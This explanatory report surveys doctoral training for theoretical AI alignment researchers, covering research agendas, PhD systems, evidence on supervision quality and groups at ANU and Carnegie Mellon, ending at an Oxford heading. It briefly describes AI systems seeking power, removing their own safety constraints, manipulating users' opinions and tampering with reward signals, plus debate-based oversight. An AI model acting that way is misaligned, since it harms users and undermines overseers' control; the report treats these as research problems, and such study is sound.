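# Doctoral training for theoretical AI alignment researchers

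## What do theoretical alignment researchers do, and how are they trained?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train models, test them, and change the training when the models misbehave. Theoretical alignment researchers mainly produce definitions, theorems, proofs and formal arguments, with experiments in a supporting role. They draw on mathematics, theoretical computer science and formal philosophy, and work in universities, AI companies, a British government institute and a few small nonprofits.

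The usual case for theory is that trial and error gives too little assurance when a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls hearing this argument from Ilya Sutskever and others when he joined the AI company OpenAI in 2022. They told him that when safety is the concern, "we tried it and it worked" is no longer enough, and people start to care what they can prove, even if they can prove much less than what is plausibly true. Aaronson accepts the argument but still expects theory to play a smaller role than experiment.

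Some of the work is closer to philosophy than to mathematics. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide, distinguishes this conceptual work from mathematical work, which produces a theorem, a counterexample or a new framework. Conceptual work uses mathematics as one tool for telling whether a problem has been solved yet, and its arguments are rarely conclusive.

### Four agendas

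Researchers group their problems into agendas, connected programmes that share a set of assumptions and usually belong to one group of people.

Agent foundations is the study of formal models of agents, including their goals, beliefs and decisions, to find out what alignment requires. One of its open problems is whether an AI system that can rewrite its own code or build a successor will keep the properties that made it safe. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, calls this the tiling problem. A set of properties "tiles" if, when both the original agent and its successor have them, the agent will not choose any modification that changes them. The problem matters even if nobody plans to let the system modify itself, because people would have to guard a system forever if it would remove its safety constraints at the first opportunity.

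Work on tiling began in formal logic, which has well-developed tools for statements that refer to themselves. Probability theory lacked such tools, so a Bayesian agent (one that holds probabilities and updates them on evidence) could not easily have beliefs about itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, addressed this with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. No feasible computer can do this, and the oracles also avoid the hard part of the problem, which is trusting a successor whose actions one cannot foresee in detail. Demski prefers to build on logical induction, a later MIRI framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that an agent has not had time to settle. This approach has yielded a limited tiling result. A newcomer needs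 logic, probability, computability theory and decision theory. Demski adds philosophical skill because he thinks new tiling theorems will require new ideas, although a mathematician could work directly on some of his subgoals.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts instead from the mathematics of machine learning. Its best-known product is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for dealing with "non-realizability" in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and observing what follows. A standard Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and gains confidence in those that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that the set includes the true environment, and non-realizability means that it doesn't. As *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains, an agent may be unable to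 consider the true environment at all. The real world is bigger than any model the agent can hold, and it contains people and other AI systems that may anticipate what the agent will do. An agent with the wrong hypotheses can become confident in a false one and keep performing badly indefinitely.

A toy case shows the remedy. Imagine a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow a rule too complicated for the agent to represent. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and will get them wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set K of probability distributions, here all those in which the even bits are 0, with no commitment about the rest. The agent then chooses the policy π whose worst case over the set is best:

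max over π of [ min over μ in K of the expected utility of π under μ ]

Theorems in this area typically bound regret, the gap between the agent's expected loss and that of the best policy for the environment. A class of environments is learnable if a single policy can make the regret approach zero in all of them as the time horizon grows. Irreversible mistakes, called "traps", are an obstacle to learnability because an agent may have to make such a mistake to discover it. The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers this ordinary theory in a full part before generalising it. The full theory also requires measure-theoretic probability and convex analysis.

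The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another Berkeley nonprofit, wants to explain neural networks, though not necessarily in terms a human could follow. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why. Suppose a second program can label each output of a model as catastrophic or harmless. Developers could then train the model to make catastrophes rarer, but only if they can estimate how rare catastrophes already are. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes takes too many runs when they are very rare. If a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

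Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) solve a simple version of the estimation problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They take a network with random weights and n neurons in each layer, and estimate its average output when the inputs are Gaussian noise. One pass through the network takes about n² operations, and sampling needs about 1/ε² passes to reach a mean squared error of ε², for a total of about n²/ε² operations. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for the activity of the neurons, layer by layer, without running any inputs. It stores that distribution as cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The algorithm handles each non-linear step with Hermite expansions,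 which are series of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables.

For small enough error targets, the computation required drops to n/ε², a factor of n less. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But these networks were untrained. A trained network has structure that the algorithm would have to find and exploit, and the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of that kind.

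Alignment researchers use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to study supervision. Many plans for training safe AI rely on humans or weaker AI systems to oversee more capable ones, and *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes using the field to create and assess such schemes. The best-developed scheme is debate, in which two strong AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its version with a claim that a judge would accept if most of the published papers in an area were correct and supported it. The first debater, Alice, asserts that two-thirds of them are and do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers (two-thirds minus one-half).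 Her opponent, Bob, picks at random among the papers she listed as supporting the claim. He catches a lie with probability at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3, or one in four, so a few repetitions are enough to make catching her likely.

If Alice had asserted that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false entry would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he does, she loses. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ, the solution of a linear program. In the two-thirds case, ρ equals 4. If each claim splits into q sub-claims and the debate goes d levels deep, Bob needs roughly ρᵈ attempts, whereas an exhaustive search would take qᵈ. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

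Debate also takes up the judge's time, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure in *Debate is efficient with your time* by counting the bits the judge must read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real AI systems do not have.

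The agendas differ in how close they are to established academic fields, which affects how people can train for them. Debate theory is recognisably complexity theory. Marshall, a co-author of Brown-Cohen's who works on it at the AI Security Institute, took his doctorate in quantum computing at Leiden. The institute's alignment team encourages such moves and expects to turn many gaps in current alignment proposals into well-defined problems within existing fields. Parts of ARC's programme also suit academics, who can take the estimation problem for one type of function and work on it alone. Tiling does not belong to an established field. Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on it in the past and was still doing so, and the agent foundations conference that *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) advertised for March 2026 had room for about 35 people.

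### The doctorate

A doctorate, or PhD, is a research degree that a university awards after several years of supervised work and an examined thesis. The supervisor (called an advisor in the United States) is the academic responsible for the student's research.

In the United States, a student can enter a doctoral program with only a bachelor's degree. Students normally apply to a department, which looks at their grades, letters of recommendation and any research they have done. Aaronson asked students who wanted to do theory for alignment to say so on their applications and to list him as a potential advisor. Students spend most of the first year or two on graduate courses. They then take qualifying examinations, which test whether they know the core of their field well enough to begin research. In mathematics, these often cover algebra and analysis, whatever the student's intended specialty.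 Students then write a thesis and defend it in an oral examination before a committee of professors that usually includes the advisor. The degree typically takes five or six years.

British doctorates are shorter, commonly three to four years, and assume more preparation, often a master's degree. Applicants usually approach a supervisor with a proposal or apply for an advertised project. Most programmes have little compulsory coursework, although some funded training centres teach for much of the first year. Students have a progress review after about a year instead of qualifying examinations. The final examination, the viva, is a private interview with at least two examiners, one from outside the university. The student's supervisor is not an examiner.

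Doctoral training in continental Europe varies by country. Students normally complete a master's degree first. The doctorate nominally takes three or four years but often takes longer, and many students are salaried employees of the university. In some countries, the defence is public.

These differences matter to a student who wants to work on an unusual topic such as tiling. In the American system, a student can spend two years learning mathematics and getting to know the faculty before proposing a topic, but an advisor who pays the student from a research grant may expect work on the grant's subject. In Britain, an applicant with a scholarship and a sympathetic supervisor can start on the chosen problem almost at once, but has less time to recover if it fails. A continental post attached to a funded project tends to leave the least choice of topic, since the grant proposal has already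 described the work.

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* suggests that a very able professor from outside the field can supervise an alignment PhD if the student can persuade them that the topic is publishable. Otherwise, it recommends a neighbouring subject, such as probability theory applied to AI, where the supervision may be better. The guide was written by someone who admits to knowing little about theoretical work, so this advice is informed opinion at best.

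### The route outside the university

The other route has no single admissions process and no fixed order of steps. In outline, a newcomer reads the alignment literature alone, takes a short taught course, finds a mentor through a residency (a full-time, non-degree research placement lasting weeks or months), and then looks for a grant or a job at a nonprofit. The 2022 guide recommended an eight-week seminar that took about five hours a week. It also suggested that newcomers test whether the work suits them by spending about 50 hours reading about one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it.

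Some people go straight to independent research. When Altair (2023) wrote *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he had been working alone for about a year, looking for a formal definition of optimisation that would cover cases as different as biological evolution and a ball rolling downhill. He compared his position to the start of a PhD and judged his level in mathematics to be that of a student about halfway through the first semester of graduate school. He hoped to have material fit for a paper by the end of his third year and a substantial body of results by the end of his sixth, which is close to an American PhD student's timetable. Because he had no advisor, he logged his time and reviewed the log periodically.

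A mentor fills part of that gap, though usually not for long. ARC's visiting positions typically last ten weeks. Demski's project ran for about fifteen weeks at ten hours a week, roughly what a full-time doctoral student works in a month. But participants spent those hours on the tiling problem itself, with the one person Demski knew of who was still pursuing it, and few doctoral students could find a supervisor in that position. Nonprofit mentors work on the problem itself, but they don't offer the degree and years of supervision that students get at a university, where the supervisor's own research is often in another area.

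A researcher can work at a nonprofit while doing a doctorate. Kosoy leads research at the nonprofit CORAL and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, in the group of the learning theorist Shay Moran. She describes her doctoral research and her nonprofit research as the same work.

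## What does doctoral supervision teach a mathematical researcher?

A mathematics textbook contains finished proofs but leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons anyone thought the theorems worth proving. Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017) argue in *Evaluating Professor Value-added* that much scientific knowledge is tacit in this way. The people who have it cannot easily put it into words, so passing it on takes deliberate effort. Universities do this mainly through doctoral supervision, in which a student spends several years working on open problems with someone who has experience solving them.

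### From coursework to the defence

Students first learn broad technical material, which American departments teach through courses and test in qualifying examinations. The supervisor plays little part in this, because other professors teach the courses and many students have not chosen a supervisor yet. Later, the supervisor tells the student what else to learn for the research, such as convex analysis for infra-Bayesianism. Physics students in Japan meet their supervisors much sooner. They name their preferred supervisors when they apply for a master's degree, and at the University of Tokyo two-thirds of the credits come from research seminars with the supervisor.

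The next skill is reading proofs critically, which largely means finding out what each assumption is for. Supervisors often teach it by having the student present a paper at the blackboard and interrupting at every step the student has taken on trust. Take a theorem that says an agent can learn a class of environments, provided they contain no traps. The student can test that assumption by dropping it. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons at every step. It earns a reward of 1 each time until it presses the wrong button, and nothing from then on. The wrong button is the left-hand one in one possible world and the right-hand one in another. If the agent's first press is left with probability p, its expected loss per step is at least p in the first world and at least 1 − p in the second. One of these is at least a half however long the agent continues, so no policy can learn both worlds.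 The student now knows why the theorem needs its assumption, and has a small counterexample to try on the next theorem.

Choosing a problem is harder to teach. Researchers call skill at it "research taste", a term that also covers judging which approaches are worth pursuing. Supervisors commonly supply the first problem, since a newcomer can't tell whether a question is open or how long it will take to answer. Later the student proposes problems, and the supervisor explains what is wrong with most of them. The supervisor's own subject strongly influences what the student ends up working on. *The classical origin of modern mathematics* (2016), a study of academic family trees, found that students very often work in the same branch of mathematics as their mentor. The longer a line of teachers and students has stayed in one branch, the more likely the next student is to stay there too. This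 must be partly because students look for supervisors in a subject they already like. But a student who wants to work on tiling will get less expert advice about which tiling problems to attempt if their supervisor works on something else.

Most attempts to prove something new fail. The student then has to decide whether the method is wrong, the statement is false or the proof just needs another month. A supervisor who has been through this many times may suggest spending a week looking for a counterexample, or trying a simpler case first, as Wu and colleagues did when they studied networks with random weights before trained ones. Supervisors also advise on when to give up, and careful ones keep a safer problem in reserve. Secure pay helps as well. *Admission predictors for success in a mathematics graduate program* (Ma, Wood and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme at a public university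 in southern California that guarantees six years of funding to students in good standing, so a student can go a year without results. Even so, only about 55% of the students it admitted between 2005 and 2010 obtained the doctorate, compared with a national average of 47.5% in mathematics.

A student writing for experts must learn which steps readers will accept without proof and which they will want proved. Supervisors teach this by marking up drafts, and they know which journals might accept the paper and how to answer referees. Some write the first paper jointly with the student, though it isn't clear that this teaches more. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025), a study of economics graduates, found that those who had published with an advisor before graduating went on to publish about as much as those who had not, after controlling for whether they had published anything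 before graduating.

Finally, the student defends the thesis. Examiners ask what is new in it, why the assumptions are there and what would happen without them, and the student has to answer alone. Beforehand, the supervisor decides that the thesis is ready, suggests examiners who know the subject, and asks the awkward questions in private.

### Alex Turner's doctorate

Alex Turner began a doctorate in Oregon in 2016 and worked on computational chemistry before finding a new advisor who would let him study AI safety. His best-known theorems show that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to gain power and keep its options open. He also worked on impact measures, penalties meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings too much. When he finished in 2022, he published a long account of what he had got wrong.

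Several of the mistakes were social. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he wanted the answers, but also because he felt he had to catch up with the alignment researchers he admired. Working through a list of prerequisites also spared him the discomfort of not knowing what to do next. He worried about losing arguments and leaving himself open to criticism. When something by a respected researcher confused him, he assumed he had misread it.

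Turner was also unhappy with his choice of problems. In 2019 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, advised him to form a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and went on reading papers and proving theorems on questions with clear boundaries. He now thinks he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier, and that he avoided admitting how little hope he had for the existing approaches to alignment.

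The list of gains is long too. He learned a good deal of mathematics. He started out bad at writing academic papers, but by the end NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had picked out two of his for special attention. He learned to notice when he was stuck, run through a list of tactics and record which worked. He also got into the habit of asking for a concrete example of any abstract claim, including his own.

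One reader, who had also done a doctorate, replied that most of the social mistakes on the list were not mistakes. Alignment has some established knowledge, and trying to catch up with the people who have it is a sensible way to learn it. A beginner who finds a paper confusing has usually misunderstood it, and confusion more often points to an error in the paper as a researcher gains experience. So students should defer at first and defer less as they learn, which is roughly what Turner did. The reader worried that newcomers would take the list as advice against deferring even at the start.

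The reply is convincing on deference but addresses the choice of problems less fully. Turner complains that he kept picking work he knew he could finish. A doctorate encourages this, because a student needs theorems to fill a thesis. Another researcher, however, thought Turner was too hard on the theorems themselves. This researcher had often given the power-seeking paper to machine-learning researchers at the AI company DeepMind, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than earlier informal essays making the same point.

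### The selection effect

Turner cannot know what he would have learned in those six years without a doctorate. Comparing groups of people raises the same problem. Many leading alignment researchers hold PhDs, but people who start a PhD differ from those who don't, so their success may reflect a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who was admitted rather than from the training.

A made-up example shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose that 1,000 people want to do alignment research and that 200 of them are already exceptionally able. With or without a doctorate, one in five of these 200 will come to lead research, as will one in a hundred of the other 800. Universities are good at spotting ability, so 160 of the first group take a doctorate but only 100 of the second. About 13% of the people with doctorates will then lead research, compared with about 2% of those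 without, even though the doctorate didn't change anyone's chances.

| | Take a doctorate | Of these, become leaders | Take no doctorate | Of these, become leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally able (200) | 160 | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Others (800) | 100 | 1 | 700 | 7 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 260 | 33 | 740 | 15 |

In this example, a doctorate has no effect on a person's chances of becoming a leader. Yet about 12.7% of the people with doctorates become leaders (33 out of 260), against 2.0% of those without (15 out of 740), and more than two-thirds of the leaders have a PhD. Someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that a doctorate multiplies a person's chances by six.

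Universities select students at admission, and many of those students never finish. Both filters can make a simple comparison overstate how useful doctorates are. The comparison will understate it if AI companies hire the ablest people before they reach graduate school. Some employers also require a PhD, in which case the degree does cause the career, though the training may have contributed nothing.

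A doctoral student who raised this problem on an online forum proposed finding people who are undecided about an offer of a doctoral place, letting chance decide for those who are willing, and later comparing those who took the place with those who didn't. The student admitted that this would be slow and, in the meantime, guessed that a PhD has perhaps a 20% chance of improving someone's research taste when nothing is known about the advisor, and about a 70% chance if the advisor has good taste and time to spare. These are one person's guesses, but they are relevant to a dispute among alignment researchers over whether newcomers should do PhDs.

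### When professors leave

Nobody has run that experiment, but some historical events are rough substitutes. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, to which most professors belonged. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, about 18%. Those 41 had produced 47% of the profession's recent output in leading journals, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

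Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the Nazi government's dismissal of professors to separate the effect of good professors from that of the good students they attract. He followed all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Even the last of them had entered university in about 1930, before anyone could have known which departments would lose professors.

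Waldinger scored each professor by the total citations to their papers published between 1925 and 1932, divided by eight. A department's quality was the average score of its professors, so it changed only when people came or went. Some departments improved because they lost professors who scored below the department's average. Waldinger then estimated how the changes in quality caused by the dismissals affected students' later careers. He compared each department with itself in other years, to remove lasting differences between departments, and with other departments in the same year, to remove anything that affected the whole country. This works if the departments would have followed similar trends without the dismissals, and Waldinger reports several checks suggesting that they would have.

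The effects were large. A rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality, a typical difference between departments, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points (the average for all students was 24%). It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points (average 19%), the chance of ever being cited by 16 points (average 30%), and the number of lifetime citations by 6.3 (average 11).

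It is less clear that supervision produced these effects. Waldinger measured the quality of departments, and a strong department also offers lectures, seminars, introductions and letters of recommendation. According to Times Higher Education, students with highly cited supervisors suffered most, which suggests that the supervisor did matter. But some of the harm may have come from losing any supervisor halfway through a thesis. The records also omit students who gave up before finishing the degree. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local department made no difference to the productivity of established professors. He attributes this to professors' existing networks of colleagues elsewhere, which students don't have.

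Kikuchi and Nakajima come closer to isolating the effect of the individual supervisor. They studied a leading physics programme in Japan, where students whose advisor retires, moves or dies usually stay and continue under another. Progress between the master's degree and the doctorate varied more from one year's students to the next in laboratories where the advisor changed, which would not happen if all advisors were equally good. From this extra variation, they estimated that an advisor one standard deviation better than average adds at least 0.64 first-author papers in top journals to a student's doctorate. Changing advisor did not in itself help or harm students on average, so disruption is a less likely explanation in this programme. However, they defined a good advisor as one whose students make more progress, so the result shows that advisors differ a great deal but not what the better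 ones do. The study also covers only one department, which is organised into laboratory groups.

Angrist and Diederichs are more sceptical. In their data on about 8,000 people with economics doctorates from eight elite American universities, students published 0.43 more papers for each extra paper that their advisor's earlier students had published on average. Ambitious students seek out advisors with good records, which could explain this correlation, so Angrist and Diederichs also compared whole graduating classes. If a famous advisor merely attracts the best students away from colleagues in the same department, the class average does not change. In this comparison, the effect of the advisors' record with students shrank and became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only the advisors' own research still clearly mattered, with each additional paper they had published in the previous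 five years adding about 0.16 to a student's total.

That agrees with Waldinger, who also measured quality by the professors' own research. A student choosing a supervisor therefore has better evidence for judging by the supervisor's recent publications than by how former students fared. All three studies concern established subjects, where publications and citations are a fair guide to the quality of someone's work. The studies provide little evidence about the benefit of a distinguished supervisor whose research doesn't cover the student's problem, as would be the case for most students of agent foundations.

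### Supervisors with few students, and with many

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) examines whether mathematicians who train many students produce students who do the same. It uses data from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online record of who supervised whom, which then listed 114,666 mathematicians. The analysis concentrates on 7,259 who graduated between 1900 and 1960, early enough for their own careers as supervisors to be over. The number of students a mathematician trains correlates with other measures of success. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained 14 students on average, compared with 3.1 for other mathematicians.

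Malmgren and colleagues shuffled the genealogy 1,000 times to find out what to expect if mentors made no difference. Each shuffle reassigned students to different mentors but kept everyone's graduation year, the number of students each person trained and the years in which those students graduated. A second set of shuffles also preserved the age gap between mentor and student, and led to the same conclusions.

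Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people in their career went on to train 37% more students than expected from the shuffled genealogies. Among students of mentors who trained ten or more, those from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

Malmgren and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. Supervisors who are young or have few students may give each student more attention, or students who hope to train many others may seek out a prolific mentor early in the mentor's career, while less ambitious students arrive later. The study has no equivalent of Waldinger's dismissals to separate the two explanations. The genealogy also relies on mathematicians to report their own records, and it counts students without measuring the quality of their mathematics.

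Joan Lakoski, a neuropharmacologist who commented on the work in The Scientist's *New scientists, better mentors?*, doubted whether it would apply to the life sciences. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, later studied chemistry, neuroscience and physics, using records of some 310,000 scientists. They defined a student's group size as the number of people the mentor trained within five years before or after the student's graduation, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest quarter. They counted a student as surviving in academia if the student trained at least one person within 25 years.

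In the 1990s, the share of students who stayed in academia was 30% to 40% lower for large groups than for small ones. Those from large groups who stayed tended to earn more citations and train more students than their counterparts from small groups. A study of successful scientists alone would therefore make large groups look like the better training. When Xing and colleagues included the people who left, students from small groups averaged more citations in all three subjects and, in neuroscience and physics, trained more students of their own.

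## Which universities supervise doctorates in alignment theory?

Alignment theory has no university departments, so students who want to work on it take a doctorate in computer science, mathematics, statistics or philosophy. The examiners judge whether the thesis adds something new to that subject, and they need not care about alignment. Students therefore have to find a part of the alignment problem that researchers in an existing field would recognise as an open question, and a supervisor who can tell whether the answer is right.

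### Turning an alignment question into a thesis

Ryan Carey did his doctorate in alignment theory in Oxford's statistics department. According to the University of Oxford's page on him, *Ryan Carey*, he had long been interested in safety problems such as AI systems that manipulate their users, and came to find causal models both useful for describing these problems and interesting in their own right. A causal model is a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. In late 2020, Carey and Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, founded a working group to study incentives with such diagrams. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, listed "sound and complete graphical criteria" for four kinds of incentive among the group's results.

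One of these concerns what an AI system has an incentive to influence. Suppose a recommendation system chooses which posts to show, the posts change the user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks, which is what the system maximises. In a diagram of these effects, a path of arrows runs from the system's decision through the opinions to its goal, so the system may gain by changing the opinions. The designers could instead make it maximise the clicks they would predict from the user's original opinions. Then no path to the goal runs through the changed opinions, and the system has no incentive to change them, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Checking for such a path is a sound and complete test, meaning that the incentive never exists without the path and that, for any diagram with the path, some choice of probabilities and payoffs creates the incentive. A statistician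 can check the proofs of soundness and completeness without holding any view on the dangers of AI.

Students in an established field can also find specialist examiners. Zhang's (2024) proposal for a thesis on computational game theory at Carnegie Mellon University lists a committee of three professors from the university and two from elsewhere, including the Nobel laureate Roger Myerson. Nobody could assemble a comparable committee of specialists for the tiling problem. A student of tiling would do better to prove something about self-reference that would interest logicians, and explain the connection to AI in the introduction.

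Publication also helps, because a peer-reviewed paper gives examiners some assurance. In 2018 IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, published *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of safety problems by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. ML Anthology's page *Hutter, Marcus* lists it alongside conventional papers from the same group on whether learning algorithms converge.

Philosophy departments suit students whose main contribution is an argument about what a rational agent should do. At the University of Texas at Austin, the AI+Human Objectives Initiative, a network of staff interested in alignment, includes four philosophers as well as computer scientists, linguists and an economist. Some British doctoral centres give students a fairly free choice of topic. In *Francis Rhys Ward*, published by the Safe and Trusted AI CDT, a student working on game theory and reinforcement learning says his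 supervisors let him pursue his own technical interests.

### The Australian National University

Marcus Hutter, a professor of computer science at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, developed a mathematical theory of ideal agents. Its central model, AIXI, considers every computable environment, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI draws on reinforcement learning and on algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Both fields already existed, so his students could find examiners for theses about very advanced AI.

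Jan Leike was one of those students. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) examines when an agent in an unknown environment counts as optimal. The abstract mentions neither safety nor alignment. He begins with negative results about AIXI, whose behaviour depends heavily on its prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has seen anything. If the prior gives great weight to a world in which the agent loses all future reward if it ever stops doing nothing, and doing nothing earns a little reward, AIXI will go on doing nothing and never find out that the belief was false. Leike also proved that if the class of environments contains all computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does as well in every environment and better in some. This is because for any policy, however foolish, there is an environment that rewards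 it and punishes the alternatives.

He then proved a positive result about Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and draws again. Write V\*(h) for the most reward any policy could expect after a history h, and V(h) for what the agent's own policy can expect. Leike showed that

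expected value of [ V\*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) ] → 0 as the number of steps t grows.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies it easily, because no action would earn it any reward. Leike therefore added an assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. With that assumption, the average regret per step also goes to zero.

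The last main result concerns several agents learning about one another. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict the others if its prior gives some weight to the policies they actually follow, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because an agent that predicts others by considering every computable policy is not itself computable, so agents of the same kind fall outside the class it considers. Game theorists were already studying this problem. Leike solved it with reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers had introduced for agents reasoning about themselves. He constructed a class of policies that contains the agents' own, and proved that agents using Thompson sampling over it come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

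Leike thanks Hutter for spending countless hours reading drafts and for forcing him to be completely rigorous. He also thanks ANU for scholarships that left him free to choose his work, and fellow students including Everitt and Daniel Filan, who later advised Alex Turner. Leike moved into experimental work soon afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) lists a paper on learning from human preferences that he wrote with colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in 2024.

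Everitt's doctorate, also under Hutter, was about agents that interfere with their own reward signal. He then continued with the subject at DeepMind. Hutter co-wrote a 2021 paper, listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, that uses causal diagrams to analyse such tampering.

New students can no longer count on Hutter's supervision at ANU. He writes in *Available Jobs and Student Projects* that he has moved to Google DeepMind in London, cannot hire at ANU, and can co-supervise new doctoral students only in exceptional circumstances.

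### Carnegie Mellon

Vincent Conitzer, a game theorist, moved from Duke University to Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department to lead the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. The lab started with $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, by Conitzer and Oesterheld, sets out the lab's agenda of developing a game theory for advanced AI agents that helps them cooperate.

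Caspar Oesterheld completed his doctorate there and was the lab's assistant director. One of his main subjects was the "safe Pareto improvement", an agreement that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have played. Part of the idea came from outside academia. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) cites a 2017 essay by Tobias Baumann on protecting AI systems from blackmail. Baumann proposed giving a system a "surrogate goal", so that a blackmailer would threaten something harmless instead of what the system's owner cares about.

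*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Each of two players can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for Player 2 than conceding, so Player 2 will never concede voluntarily. Each player might expect to dare while the other swerves, in which case neither will accept a compromise such as tossing a coin.

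Before playing, however, they can sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the two words will determine what they actually do and who pays whom.

| Words written (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
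| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which choices are best, so the players face the same strategic problem and should write whatever they would have played. Neither player loses in any row, and they never have to agree on what would have happened without the agreement.

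The argument assumes that the players would treat the two games alike, and that they can bind themselves and transfer payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that if the players can sell an outsider a contract that depends on the words written, safe improvements exist in almost every game that isn't purely competitive. The proofs are ordinary game theory, so any game theorist could examine them.

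Oesterheld left academia and works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile by the mentorship program MATS. He tries to improve AI models' reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can verify. Conitzer was still directing the lab in May 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vincent Conitzer*, and had at least one other doctoral student, Emanuel Tewolde, in 2025. Students apply to the Computer Science Department, but may want to ask Conitzer first whether he expects to have a place, particularly since the Cooperative AI Foundation lists its grant to the lab as ending in 2025.

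### Oxford

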